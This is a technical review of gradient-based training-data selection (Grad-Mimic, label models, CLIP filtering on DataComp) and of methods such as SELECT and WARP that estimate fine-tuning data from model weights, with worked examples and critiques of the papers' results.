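For a classifier, the last layer is also a good place to look for wrong labels. It computes the raw score of each class as an inner product between the example's features and that class's own weights. Let $d_k$ be the amount by which the raw score of class $k$ would rise if the learner kept its features but took over the reference's last layer. With the usual classification loss, the numerator of the mimic score works out to

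$$\langle -g, v\rangle = d_{\text{label}} - \sum_k q_k\, d_k$$

where $q_k$ is the learner's current probability for class $k$. In other words, an example scores well if the reference's last layer would raise the labelled class by more than the average class.

Suppose an image shows a cat and the only classes are "cat" and "truck". The learner gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, and the reference's last layer would raise the raw score of "cat" by 3 and lower that of "truck" by 2. The average change, weighted by the learner's probabilities, is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5. The numerator is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 if the image is labeled "cat" and −2 − 1.5 = −3.5 if it is labeled "truck".

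This calculation makes sense only if the reference's last layer works with the learner's features. It does in linear probing, as long as both models keep the same pretrained layers underneath. Networks trained separately may arrange their features differently.

Scoring examples on the last layer alone while training every layer also assumes that an example that is good for the last layer is good for the others. That is reasonable for wrong labels, which harm the training of every layer, but a score from the last layer may not show whether an unusual image would help the earlier layers learn something new. Huang and colleagues tried the deeper layers of the network, 8 to 12, as the target on four image datasets. The last layer did best on all four but never beat the runner-up by more than a point, so the choice does not seem to matter much.

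### Turning scores into a filter

A score from a single step is an unreliable basis for discarding an example, because it depends on the learner's weights at that step and, after the softmax, on the rest of the batch. B gets a share of 0.31 in the batch above, slightly less than an equal share, but it would get 0.92 in a batch with two copies of C.

Raw scores from different steps are also hard to compare. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that uses mimic scores for another purpose, therefore rescales them within each step. The paper attributes the problem to the shrinking length of $v_t$, but the formula already divides by that length, so changes in the gradients seem a more likely cause.

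In its offline stage, after the training run, Grad-Mimic therefore converts the scores at each step into votes to keep or drop. Huang and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

- A threshold keeps every example whose share is above $1/b$, the equal share. In the batch above, only A passes.
- Clustering sorts the scores into two groups and keeps the higher one. The simpler version is k-means, which puts each score with the nearer of two group averages. The other fits two bell curves to the scores (a Gaussian mixture model).
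- A top-$k$ rule keeps a fixed percentage of the examples, which suits a developer with a fixed training budget.

The last rule always drops some examples, and k-means always splits the data into two groups as long as the scores differ, so both would discard examples even from a perfectly clean dataset.

Grad-Mimic then combines the votes from different training steps with a "label model", a tool from weak supervision, the field that builds training labels from several unreliable sources. Each step is a source, and the label to recover is "keep" or "drop". A majority vote would be simpler, but some steps are more reliable than others. Very early in training, for instance, the learner's gradients may be of little help in identifying wrong labels.

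A label model estimates how accurate each source is without seeing any correct answers. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, give the simplest method. Write each vote and each true answer as +1 or −1, and let $a_i$ be the average product of source $i$'s vote and the truth. A source that is right 90% of the time has $a_i = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. If two sources make errors independently, the average product of their votes is $a_i a_j$, which anyone can compute from the votes alone. Three sources give three such products, enough to solve for all three accuracies:

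$$|a_1| = \sqrt{\left|\frac{(a_1a_2)(a_1a_3)}{a_2a_3}\right|}$$

For example, suppose the first source agrees with each of the other two on 66% of examples, and those two agree with each other on 58%. The average products are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. The formula gives 0.8 for the first source and 0.4 for each of the others, so their accuracies are 90%, 70% and 70%. If the first source votes to drop an example and the other two vote to keep it, a majority vote would keep it. The label model instead multiplies the odds, 1/9 × 7/3 × 7/3 = 0.60, which makes the probability of "keep" 38% if good and bad examples are equally common. Grad-Mimic drops this example because it keeps only those with a probability above 50%.

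The formula gives only the size of each accuracy. The sign of each accuracy comes from assuming that the sources are better than random on the whole. If the reference were so misleading that most votes were backwards, it would be impossible to tell from the votes alone.

The independence assumption is a bigger concern. The paper on *Snorkel*, the system Grad-Mimic uses by default, describes an extreme case with ten sources (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017). Five always vote alike and are right half the time, and the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes independence estimates that the first five are 100% accurate and the other five 50% accurate, because it counts agreement between sources as evidence of accuracy.

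In Grad-Mimic, all the votes on an example come from the same learner, the same reference and the same label. If the reference is wrong about a rare breed of dog, it may well be wrong at every step, and the label model would count the repeated error as agreement. Combining votes across steps can average out noise from individual batches, but it can't correct the reference's errors. Ratner and colleagues built a method for detecting correlated sources, and *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision* (Ratner, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) introduced a later system that can account for known dependencies. Grad-Mimic's algorithm listing includes neither.

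Label models beat majority voting when Huang and colleagues corrupted half the labels in six image datasets. Majority voting reached F1-scores between 89 and 94, while Snorkel, a label model, scored between 94 and 98. A score of 100 would mean finding every wrong label without flagging any correct ones. Combining the votes took less than a second.

A label model helps most when each example has a moderate number of votes. With very few votes there is little disagreement to resolve, as Ratner and colleagues point out, and with very many a simple majority is nearly always right. The image tests lasted 5 or 10 "training steps", which must mean passes through the data, since five batches of 32 would cover only 160 images. Each image therefore got 5 or 10 votes, enough that a label model can help. The smaller CLIP run saw 12.8 million samples from a pool of 10.7 million pairs, so if the votes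 came only from training, the typical pair had one vote and a label model had almost nothing to combine.

### The convergence argument

Huang and colleagues support the re-weighting with a theorem that compares an ordinary step and a re-weighted step from the same weights $\theta_t$ by how close each ends to the optimal weights $\theta_*$. For simplicity, both steps use the whole dataset of $n$ examples as one batch.

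The proof begins with the distance to the reference. Let $\theta^{\text{gd}}$ be the learner's weights after the ordinary step and $\theta^{\text{gm}}$ its weights after the re-weighted step. Lemma 9.1 is an exact identity:

$$\lVert\theta^{\text{gm}}-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2 = \lVert\theta^{\text{gd}}-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2 - \eta R$$

$$R = 2\lVert v_t\rVert\,(\hat m - \bar m) - \eta\,\big(\lVert\hat g\rVert^2 - \lVert\bar g\rVert^2\big)$$

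Here $\bar m$ and $\bar g$ are the plain averages of the scores and gradients, and $\hat m$ and $\hat g$ are the averages weighted by the shares. The first term, which Huang and colleagues equivalently write as a covariance, is the gain from re-weighting. It is never negative, because the softmax gives larger shares to higher scores. The second term reduces this gain when the re-weighted step is longer than the unweighted one.

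In the worked example, the weighted average score is 0.85 and the plain average is 0.20, so the gain is 2 × 5 × 0.65, or about 6.5. With a learning rate of 1, the offsetting term is about 0.7. The learner starts at a distance of 5 from the reference. The ordinary step would reduce that distance to 4.81, and the re-weighted step would reduce it to 4.15.

Lemma 9.2 replaces the gain with a lower bound that depends on how unequal the shares are. If $p$ is the list of shares and $u$ is the list of equal shares, $1/n$ each, then

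$$\lVert v_t\rVert\,(\hat m - \bar m) \ \ge\ \tau\,\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert p-u\rVert^2$$

The bound follows from a limit on how fast softmax outputs can change as the scores change. The re-weighted step therefore ends closer to the reference than a step along the plain average gradient if the learning rate is small enough, or if the re-weighted gradient has a norm no larger than the plain average's (Lemma 9.3).

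Of course, the aim of training is to reach the optimum, and the reference is only a stand-in for it. Let $\epsilon$ be the distance between the reference and the optimum, and let $\kappa$ be the length of the longest gradient in the dataset. Theorem 9.4 is

$$\lVert\theta^{\text{gm}}-\theta_*\rVert^2 \le \lVert\theta^{\text{gd}}-\theta_*\rVert^2 - \eta\Big[\,2\tau\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert p-u\rVert^2 - 4\epsilon\kappa - \eta\kappa^2\Big]$$

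The first term in the brackets is the guaranteed gain. The term $4\epsilon\kappa$ is the penalty for aiming at the reference instead of the optimum. Neither step can be longer than $\eta\kappa$, so their endpoints are at most $2\eta\kappa$ apart, and in the worst case the whole of that difference points the wrong way. The last term covers overshooting. The re-weighted step is sure to end at least as close to the optimum if

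$$\eta < \frac{2\tau\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert p-u\rVert^2 - 4\epsilon\kappa}{\kappa^2}$$

If $4\epsilon\kappa$ is as large as the guaranteed gain, no positive learning rate satisfies this condition, and the theorem guarantees nothing.

In the worked example, every gradient has length 1 and the guaranteed gain is about 1.12. With a perfect reference, the guarantee holds for any learning rate below 1.12. If the reference is 0.1 away from the optimum, the limit falls to 0.72, and at a distance of 0.28 the guarantee no longer holds for any learning rate.

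Re-weighting can still help beyond that point, because the penalty assumes the worst direction for the reference's error, and in most directions the error does less damage. If the optimum were at (3, 0), the reference would be 4 away from it, yet with a learning rate of 1 the re-weighted step would end 2.35 from the optimum, closer than the ordinary step at 2.67. If the optimum were at (3, −4), the re-weighted step would end further away, at 5.08 against 4.81.

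The bound is also loose because Lemma 9.2 guarantees a gain of only 1.12, while the true gain is 6.5. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves a tighter limit on how fast softmax outputs can change, which doubles the guaranteed gain to 2.25. That would let the reference be twice as far from the optimum, but most of the gap between the guaranteed and true gains would remain.

At low temperatures, the gain guaranteed by the lemma falls as the true gain rises. In the example, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the true gain from 6.5 to 7.9 but reduces the guaranteed gain from 1.12 to 0.63.

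The size of the dataset matters even more. Suppose half the labels are wrong and the re-weighting works perfectly, dividing all the influence equally among the correct half. Then $\lVert p-u\rVert^2$ is exactly $1/n$. With the same temperature, distance and gradient length as in the worked example, the reference must be within 0.04 of the optimum for a batch of 32, and within 0.000025 for a dataset of 50,000. No realistic reference would meet the second requirement, so the theorem can't explain why Grad-Mimic works on real datasets. Lemma 9.1 gives a better idea of the benefit, because the true gain doesn't shrink with $n$ in this way. Nobody can check the theorem's condition directly anyway, since $\epsilon$ depends on the unknown optimum.

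The theorem compares a single step of the two learners from the same starting point. After that step they are at different points, so the theorem can't be applied repeatedly to show that a whole run converges faster. It bounds the distance to the optimum rather than the loss, and weights closer to the optimum can still have a higher loss. The setup assumes a smooth loss and gradient noise with fixed variance, but the final bound uses neither assumption. The proof is for plain gradient descent, whereas the image experiments used AdamW. If the scores come from the last layer alone, the argument covers only the distance within that layer.

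The prediction that the guarantee lapses near the reference still looks sound. Since $\lVert p-u\rVert^2$ is below 1, the guaranteed gain is below $2\tau\lVert v_t\rVert$, which shrinks as the learner approaches the reference, while the penalty does not. With a temperature of 0.5 and gradients of length 1, the guarantee must lapse once the learner is within $4\epsilon$ of the reference. At that range the learner may be about as close to the optimum as the reference is, and the direction to the reference is no longer a good guide. A developer could allow for this by raising the temperature late in the run, so that training gradually returns to the plain average.

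## Test on web-scraped image and caption pairs

The theorem does not determine the size of the benefit, which has to be measured by experiment. Huang and colleagues corrupted the labels of small image datasets themselves, so they knew which labels were wrong and could check the mimic score against them. Nobody has a list of the bad pairs among images and captions scraped from the web, so the only way to test the score on them is to use it in training a model and measure how well the model does on DataComp's 38 tests.

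### The set-up

Huang and colleagues used the two smallest DataComp pools, which nominally hold 12.8 million and 128 million pairs. DataComp distributes web addresses, some of which no longer worked, so only 10.7 million and 101.9 million pairs were left. They warn that their scores may therefore not be comparable with other groups' results. The learner was a CLIP model trained from scratch in batches of 4,096 pairs. It saw 12.8 million samples on the small pool (3,125 steps) and 128 million on the medium pool (31,250 steps).

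The reference was a public CLIP model with the same architecture, ViT-B/32, trained on 1.4 billion pairs. Gadre and colleagues selected those pairs from DataComp's full pool, partly by CLIP score (the image-caption similarity that a trained CLIP model computes).

The target direction covered a single weight matrix in the last block of either the image encoder or the text encoder. Huang and colleagues call this matrix the final MLP layer, but another matrix and a final projection come after it. The formula from the previous section, which explains why a classifier's last layer exposes wrong labels, therefore doesn't apply here. A pair's mimic score can also change from batch to batch, because its loss depends on the other pairs in the batch.

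### Re-weighting during training

These are the results for the best small-scale setting and the only medium-scale one, both with the image encoder as the target and a temperature of 0.05:

| Pool | Training | ImageNet | ImageNet variants | VTAB | Retrieval | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Ordinary | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.139 | 0.114 | 0.131 |
| Small | Grad-Mimic | 0.026 | 0.037 | 0.162 | 0.118 | 0.146 |
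| Medium | Ordinary | 0.171 | 0.148 | 0.253 | 0.217 | 0.254 |
| Medium | Grad-Mimic | 0.169 | 0.151 | 0.262 | 0.216 | 0.258 |

VTAB is a collection of varied image-classification tasks, and in the retrieval tests the model must find the caption for an image or the image for a caption. The largest gains on both pools were on VTAB. ImageNet accuracy did not change on the small pool and fell slightly on the medium one, by about 100 of the 50,000 test images, which is within sampling error.

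Huang and colleagues report one result for each setting, with no repeated runs or error bars. Their only test with different random seeds used small image datasets. The lack of repeated runs matters most on the small pool, where the learners are barely trained. An ImageNet accuracy of 2.6% is better than chance for 1,000 classes but too low to be useful. A gain of 0.015 in the average is a total of 0.57 across the 38 tests. Some of those tests have only two classes, so a learner near chance can gain or lose several points on them by luck.

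The best evidence for a real effect on the small pool is that Grad-Mimic beat ordinary training in all ten settings that Huang and colleagues tried:

| Target | τ = 0.03 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.07 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 0.133 | 0.146 | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.145 |
| Text encoder | 0.136 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.139 |

But all ten comparisons use the same ordinary run as their baseline, so if that run did unusually badly by chance, all ten gains are too large. Raising the temperature evens out the shares, which should shrink the gain. Between 0.05 and 0.5, however, the gain hardly changed for the image encoder and grew for the text encoder. The scores may vary so widely that the shares are still very unequal at 0.5, or part of the gain may have nothing to do with the weighting.

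The image encoder was the better target at four of the five temperatures, with an average of 0.143 against 0.136. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference. Either target should be able to register a bad caption, because the loss compares the outputs of the two networks and its gradient in each one depends on both. They report no medium-scale run with the text encoder, so the preference for the image encoder rests on single runs of barely trained models. (A reference trained on 372 times less data also gave a gain on the small pool.)

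The medium run is the fairer test because it apparently reused the best small-scale setting instead of being the best of ten. Grad-Mimic gained 0.004 over its baseline in that run, reaching 0.258 on a pool with some pairs missing. Gadre and colleagues had already reached 0.258 with ordinary training on the complete medium pool, so two ordinary runs of nearly the same recipe differ by as much as Grad-Mimic and its baseline do. The missing pairs or normal variation between runs may explain that difference, but either way a single gain of this size is weak evidence.

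It is also small compared with the gain on the small image datasets that Huang and colleagues corrupted themselves. With half the labels wrong, Grad-Mimic raised average accuracy over six such datasets from 69.5% to 74.5% when training only the last layer.

### What "20.7% fewer steps" measures

The best-known result from these experiments, that Grad-Mimic trained CLIP with 20.7% fewer steps, comes from the learning curves on the medium pool. Huang and colleagues don't say where they compare the curves, but they probably mean that Grad-Mimic reached the ordinary run's final score after about 24,800 of the 31,250 steps. The models in the table trained for all 31,250 steps.

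If that reading is right, the 20.7% saving in steps and the 0.004 gain in score are the same result expressed in two ways, so any doubt about the gain applies equally to the saving. Learning curves flatten toward the end of a run, so a very small lead in score can look like a large lead in steps.

Fewer steps may also not mean less computation, because each Grad-Mimic step takes more work than an ordinary one. If each step took 26% longer, the saving would disappear. Keeping a separate gradient for each pair for the target matrix would mean storing 9.7 billion numbers per batch, although the inner products can be computed without storing the gradients. When Huang and colleagues compared the runtimes of selection methods, ordinary training was the fastest per batch, but they don't report runtimes for CLIP.

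### The mimic score as a filter

For the second stage, Huang and colleagues took the scores from their best re-weighted model, used them to filter the pool, and trained a second CLIP model on the remaining pairs. They compared this with two existing filters. "Basic filtering" is a set of hand-written rules about caption length, caption language and image size. The CLIP-score filter keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity according to OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The results on the medium pool were:

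| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101.9 million | 0.171 | 0.254 |
| Basic filtering | 30 million | 0.209 | 0.267 |
| Mimic score, top 30% | 29 million | 0.192 | 0.268 |
| CLIP score, top 30% | 30 million | 0.275 | 0.321 |
| CLIP score, minus the mimic score's bottom 5% | 28.1 million | 0.270 | 0.323 |
| CLIP score, minus the mimic score's bottom 10% | 27.7 million | 0.274 | 0.323 |
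| CLIP score, minus the mimic score's bottom 30% | 25.3 million | 0.264 | 0.322 |

On its own, the mimic filter did about as well as the hand-written rules, but worse on ImageNet. The CLIP-score filter improved the average by 0.067, compared with 0.014 for the mimic filter.

Results on the small pool were similar. With 3 million pairs each, the mimic filter averaged 0.135, the rules 0.141 and the CLIP-score filter 0.165. Keeping 35% of the pairs by mimic score raised the average to 0.143, and keeping 40% lowered it again to 0.139. These changes between nearly identical filters are as large as the differences between the mimic filter and the rules, so the ranking of those two is uncertain, but the CLIP-score filter is clearly ahead of both.

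Huang and colleagues call the CLIP score a strong baseline because its model was trained on hundreds of millions of pairs, but the reference model for the mimic score was trained on 1.4 billion. Anyone who can download the reference model's weights can also run it on the pool to compute CLIP scores. This would take about a quarter of the computation of the medium training run, because it needs no gradients. The shortage of public training data therefore doesn't prevent the use of CLIP scores either. Mimic scores are a by-product of training, however, so a developer who already plans a first run can get them with little extra computation.

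The evidence for using the mimic score as a complement is in the last three rows of the table. Huang and colleagues presented the filter in this role at a workshop in July 2025, and they wrote in their ICML summary that it removed 4.7 million pairs "while boosting performance". The average rose by 0.001, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 0.275 to 0.264. On the small pool, removing 0.4 million of the CLIP filter's 3 million pairs lowered the average from 0.165 to 0.164, and removing 0.3 million lowered it to 0.163.

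The safest conclusion is that the learner can do without some of the pairs the CLIP filter selects. The results don't show whether the mimic score is good at finding those pairs, because Huang and colleagues report no run that removed the same number at random. The learner sees 128 million samples whatever the filter, so it goes through 30 million pairs about 4.3 times and 25.3 million about 5.1 times. Losing a random sixth of the pairs might also have made little difference. Because the number of samples is fixed, the smaller dataset reduces downloads and storage but not training computation.

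Later filters have achieved much higher accuracy than all of these results. *Filter Like You Test*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, reached 40.1% on ImageNet at DataComp's medium scale, 2 points above any earlier result. It learns how to combine the scores from several existing methods, using gradients from the training sets of downstream tasks. The mimic score was designed partly to avoid that kind of dependence on extra datasets. However, including it in a learned combination would be a good way to test whether it adds anything to the other scores.

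### High- and low-scoring pairs

In random samples from the top 5% by mimic score, the captions are mostly detailed and fit their images. Samples from the bottom 5% have short captions, often unrelated to the picture. Low-ranked captions tend to be either one or two words long or longer than 77 tokens, the limit for CLIP's text network. Hand-written rules also use caption length, which may partly explain why the mimic filter and basic filtering performed so similarly.

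Mimic scores and CLIP scores are positively correlated, and about half of the pairs in the bottom 30% by mimic score have a CLIP score below 0.2. If the two scores were unrelated, 30% of the pairs in any band of mimic scores would also pass the CLIP filter. Judging by the filter sizes, which are rounded, only about 15% of the bottom 30% by mimic score passed (4.7 million of 30.6 million), but more than a third of the bottom 5% did (1.9 million of 5.1 million). The lowest mimic scores therefore don't seem to be a reliable sign of a bad caption. This may be because an unusual image with a good caption can have a large gradient, and the pair gets a very low score if that gradient points away from the reference.

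Huang and colleagues also propose the average mimic score as a measure of a whole dataset's quality. They computed it for datasets that others had already filtered, using various CLIP-score filters and one filter based on object detection. The score had a correlation of 0.958 with the performance gained by training on each dataset. They do not state how many datasets there were, so readers cannot calculate the uncertainty in this correlation. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.49 to 0.997 with five datasets, and from 0.83 to 0.99 with ten.

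Nearly all of these datasets came from the same kind of filter, and the average mimic score does not reliably predict performance across different kinds of filter. Selecting the top 30% of pairs by mimic score gives close to the highest average possible for a dataset of that size, yet the resulting dataset scored 0.268, against 0.321 for the CLIP filter's selection. A high average may partly reflect resemblance to the reference model's training data, since pairs from that data are somewhat more likely than others to get high mimic scores.

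## Recovering training data from weights: SELECT and WARP

If examples from a reference model's training data tend to get high mimic scores, the scores might help an outsider identify that data. Huang and colleagues tested this on DataComp's small pool. They ran several existing filters on the pool, trained a CLIP model on each filtered set, and used each model as the reference for a Grad-Mimic run on the whole pool. For each run, they selected the top-scoring pairs, up to the size of the reference's training set, and counted how many were in that set.

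The overlap was 42.6% for the training set from DataComp's best filter. A random selection of the same size overlapped by 28.4%, which is the training set's share of the pool. The overlap was about 38% for two sets chosen by CLIP score, compared with 26% for random selection.

The main privacy question is membership inference, or whether an outsider can tell that a particular example was in the training set. These scores are far too imprecise for that. They flagged 43% of the pairs in the training set but also 23% of the pairs outside it, and more than half of the flagged pairs were false alarms.

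The scores may not reflect membership in the training data. All the filters favoured captions that fit their images, and such pairs tend to get high mimic scores whether or not the reference was trained on them. A better test would be to train the reference on a random half of the filtered pairs and check whether that half scores higher than the other. Huang and colleagues report no such test and describe membership inference as future work.

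### From a weight change back to data

An outsider has more to go on when a developer releases both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it. Subtracting the base weights $\theta_0$ from the fine-tuned weights $\theta_f$ gives a "task vector". If the developer used plain gradient descent, the task vector is the sum of all the training steps:

$$\theta_f - \theta_0 = -\eta\,(\bar g_0 + \bar g_1 + \dots + \bar g_{T-1})$$

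Here $\bar g_t$ is the average gradient of the batch at step $t$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The fine-tuning data therefore determine the task vector, but the gradients from many different datasets could add up to the same vector. The outsider also doesn't know the intermediate weights at which the developer computed the gradients.

Researchers first worked on this problem with images. *Dataset distillation* compresses a large dataset into a few synthetic examples (despite the name, it does not involve copying a teacher's outputs). The thesis *Learning to Imitate Datasets by Long-Range Matching of Expert Training Trajectories* describes a version called trajectory matching, which trains a network on the synthetic images for several steps, then adjusts the images to bring the resulting weights closer to those reached by training on real data. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained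 Neural Networks*, Haim, Vardi and colleagues recovered a significant fraction of a classifier's training data from its weights in some cases, which is a much more direct threat to privacy than the overlap above.

These methods need gradients with respect to the input, but text consists of discrete tokens, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces SELECT, a method that searches existing text for examples that would produce a similar weight change.

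### How SELECT works

SELECT needs the base model, the fine-tuned model and a "seed set" of public text. It has five steps:

1. The fine-tuned model labels every seed text. A news classifier has to put each Wikipedia passage into one of its news categories, however poor the fit.
2. SELECT computes each labelled text's gradient for the last layer only.
3. A random projection shrinks each gradient to 4,096 numbers. By a result called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this nearly preserves the inner products between vectors.
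4. SELECT repeats the gradient computation at several interpolated checkpoints, which are points on the straight line between the base and fine-tuned weights. They stand in for the real checkpoints that the developer did not release.
5. A greedy search builds the selection one text at a time, aiming for a total that points along the task vector.

The labels make the fine-tuned model a teacher as well as a reference. The projection makes the search practical. If the last layer is GPT-2 medium's output matrix, each gradient has about 51 million numbers, and the projection makes it about 12,500 times smaller. Even with only 512 numbers per text, SELECT still beat random selection.

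As printed, the objective has the wrong sign. It favours texts whose gradients point from the base model to the fine-tuned one, but training moves against the gradient, so those texts would push the base model the other way. With the sign corrected and a single checkpoint, SELECT looks for the set $B$ that maximizes

$$\sum_{x \in B} \langle -\nabla \ell(x; \theta_0),\; \theta_f - \theta_0 \rangle$$

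A bigger problem with this formula is that each text contributes a fixed amount regardless of what else is in the set, so the best set is always the $k$ texts with the highest individual values. This is ordinary top-$k$ ranking, which Morris and colleagues use as a baseline and which does far worse than SELECT in their experiments. They justify the greedy search by diminishing returns, which a plain sum does not have. The algorithm listing does not resolve this, because after each choice it adds the chosen gradient to every candidate's gradient, which raises all the inner products equally and leaves their order unchanged.

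The greedy step in the experiments must therefore have compared something else, most likely the angle or the distance between the running total and the task vector. Suppose the base model is at (0, 0), the fine-tuned model is at (5, 5), and three texts would move the base model by A = (4, 1), B = (4, 0.8) and C = (1, 3). Their inner products with the task vector are 25, 24 and 20, so top-$k$ with $k = 2$ chooses A and B. These add up to (8, 1.8), which is a distance of 4.4 from the fine-tuned model and 32 degrees from the direction of the task vector. A greedy search by either angle or distance chooses A and C, which add up to (5, 4), a distance of 1 from the fine-tuned model and 6 degrees from the direction of the task vector.

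The distance version can be written out. If $S$ is the sum of the chosen steps and $v$ is the task vector, the squared distance to the fine-tuned model falls by

$$2\langle S, v\rangle - \lVert S\rVert^2$$

The first term is twice the plain sum. The second is a penalty that grows when the steps resemble one another, which causes the diminishing returns. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) uses this quantity to measure how far each batch moved a language model toward its own final weights. *Influential Language Data Selection via Gradient Trajectory Pursuit* (2024) likewise argues for choosing examples jointly, citing the JEST results on batch selection.

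### What SELECT recovered

Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on 10,000 examples from each of three datasets: AG News (four news topics), DBPedia (14 kinds of encyclopedia entry) and IMDB (positive and negative film reviews). The seed set was 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Each method chose 1,000 of them, and the base model then trained on the choice. These are the resulting accuracies:

| Training data | AG News | DBPedia | IMDB |
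|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 65.6% | 40.2% | 55.2% |
| Top-$k$ | 48.0% | 20.5% | 53.2% |
| Top-$k$, balanced by class | 61.2% | 40.0% | 57.7% |
| Lowest perplexity | 63.0% | 53.0% | 54.4% |
| SELECT | 80.1% | 59.9% | 63.8% |
| True fine-tuning data | 88.3% | 88.0% | 80.9% |

The fine-tuned model's labels account for much of this. On AG News, guessing would give 25%, and random passages with those labels give 65.6%. So the labels add about 41 points, and SELECT's choice of passages adds another 14. On DBPedia, the labels add 33 points and the selection adds 20. On IMDB, where guessing would give 50%, the labels add only 5 points and the selection adds 9, probably because few Wikipedia passages express an opinion about a film.

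Top-$k$ does worse than random selection because the passages with the highest scores resemble one another. Many of them belong to the same class, and forcing equal numbers from each class raises accuracy by 13 points on AG News and 20 on DBPedia. That only brings top-$k$ to about the level of random selection, so the passages within each class must also be redundant. SELECT balances the classes without an explicit constraint, because the total update from its selected passages has to include the changes for every class to point along the task vector.

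All of these accuracies are somewhat optimistic because Morris and colleagues used a validation set, which an outsider would not have. They trained each model for 100 passes through its 1,000 examples and kept the version that performed best on that set.

SELECT finds useful substitutes for the fine-tuning data, but they are not very similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues measured similarity with a distance between the two sets' sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). On AG News, the distance to the true data was 1.11 for random passages and 1.07 for those SELECT chose. A selection made entirely of true examples would have had a distance of 0.685. The low-perplexity passages were slightly closer than SELECT's, at 1.06, but accuracy with them was 17 points lower.

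A better seed set does not always help much. Using IMDB reviews instead of Wikipedia passages as the seed set raised accuracy on IMDB from 64.8% to 75.6%. Using DBPedia entries instead of Wikipedia passages raised accuracy on DBPedia only from 59.4% to 60.3%, far below the 88% from the true data. The remaining gap on DBPedia must have another cause, such as choosing too few examples for 14 classes.

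In another test, Morris and colleagues mixed the true AG News data into the seed set. Accuracy and similarity both improved as the share of true data rose from about 10% to 90%. They conclude that an outsider may be able to locate leaked fine-tuning data this way. However, a random draw from a pool with more true data would contain more of it too, so the trend alone is weak evidence for this. For now, SELECT is more of a concern for companies that want to keep their data recipes secret than for people whose data is in a training set.

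### The low-perplexity baseline

Morris and colleagues also fine-tuned two Llama-3.2 models on ordinary documents. This removes the need for class labels, because the next token in the text serves as the target. They measured success by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better:

| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 4.15 | 3.31 |
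| Top-$k$ | 20.97 | 9.93 |
| Lowest perplexity | 2.63 | 2.76 |
| SELECT | 2.61 | 2.30 |
| True fine-tuning data | 2.15 | 2.01 |

The low-perplexity baseline chooses the documents that a language model finds easiest to predict. It needs no gradients or weight subtraction, yet it nearly matches SELECT on the smaller model. SELECT does clearly better on the larger model. With only two models, it's hard to say how often using the weights improves much on a simple loss-based ranking.

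SELECT's results also depend on the optimizer used in the original fine-tuning. In a test on the 1-billion-parameter model, its perplexity was 1.97 to 2.12 with plain gradient descent, 2.15 to 2.38 with Adam and 2.44 to 2.73 with AdamW. This makes sense because only plain gradient descent makes the task vector an exact sum of gradients. Adam rescales the step for each weight, and AdamW also shrinks the weights at every step, regardless of the data. Random selection never did better than 3.39, so SELECT works even when the outsider does not know which optimizer the developer used.

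### WARP: recovering the proportions

WARP, the follow-up to Grad-Mimic, has the more modest goal of estimating what share of the fine-tuning data came from each of several known domains. It requires a small set of labelled examples from every domain, but their proportions don't have to match those of the fine-tuning data.

WARP places 15 interpolated checkpoints between the base and fine-tuned models. At each checkpoint, it computes every example's mimic score using the fine-tuned model as the reference, rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, and averages them by domain. If a domain made up much of the fine-tuning data, its gradients should point along the task vector and its average should be high.

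There are two ways to turn these averages into proportions. The simpler one is to average over the checkpoints and apply a softmax, so the result depends on the softmax temperature. The other is to fine-tune many models on known mixtures and train a small network, the "projector", to predict the mixture from the scores.

Huang and colleagues tested WARP on four text datasets with 3 to 10 classes each, treating each class as a domain. For each dataset, they drew 40 random mixtures and fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 small on 5,000 examples of each mixture. They trained the projector on 32 of the 40 models and used it to predict the mixtures of the other 8, rotating which 8 were held out. The table gives the mean absolute error in a domain's estimated share, averaged over the datasets. An error of 0.05 means that a domain with a true share of 40% might typically be estimated at 35% or 45%.

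| Method | BERT | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference by loss | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP, softmax, real checkpoints | 0.214 | 0.154 |
| WARP, softmax, linear interpolation | 0.086 | 0.130 |
| WARP, projector, real checkpoints | 0.074 | 0.121 |
| WARP, projector, spherical interpolation | 0.130 | 0.172 |
| WARP, projector, linear interpolation | 0.047 | 0.104 |
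| WARP, projector, TIES interpolation | 0.046 | 0.109 |

(TIES is a method for merging models. The paper's text gives slightly different averages, but these match the results for the individual datasets.)

The best version of WARP clearly beats a uniform guess, by a factor of more than three on BERT, but its advantage over membership inference is less certain. The membership inference baseline counts the examples in each domain whose loss falls by more than a threshold from the base model to the fine-tuned one. It did better than both linear and TIES interpolation with the projector on two of the four datasets for BERT and two for GPT-2. Huang and colleagues write that the softmax version of WARP also outperforms all the baselines, but membership inference had lower error on BERT.

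The two methods use closely related information, since a mimic score is roughly a difference in loss divided by the distance between the models. If the gradients cover all the weights, adding up the inner products along the straight line gives that difference exactly:

$$\int_0^1 \langle -\nabla\ell(\theta_0 + \alpha v),\, v\rangle\, d\alpha = \ell(\theta_0) - \ell(\theta_f)$$

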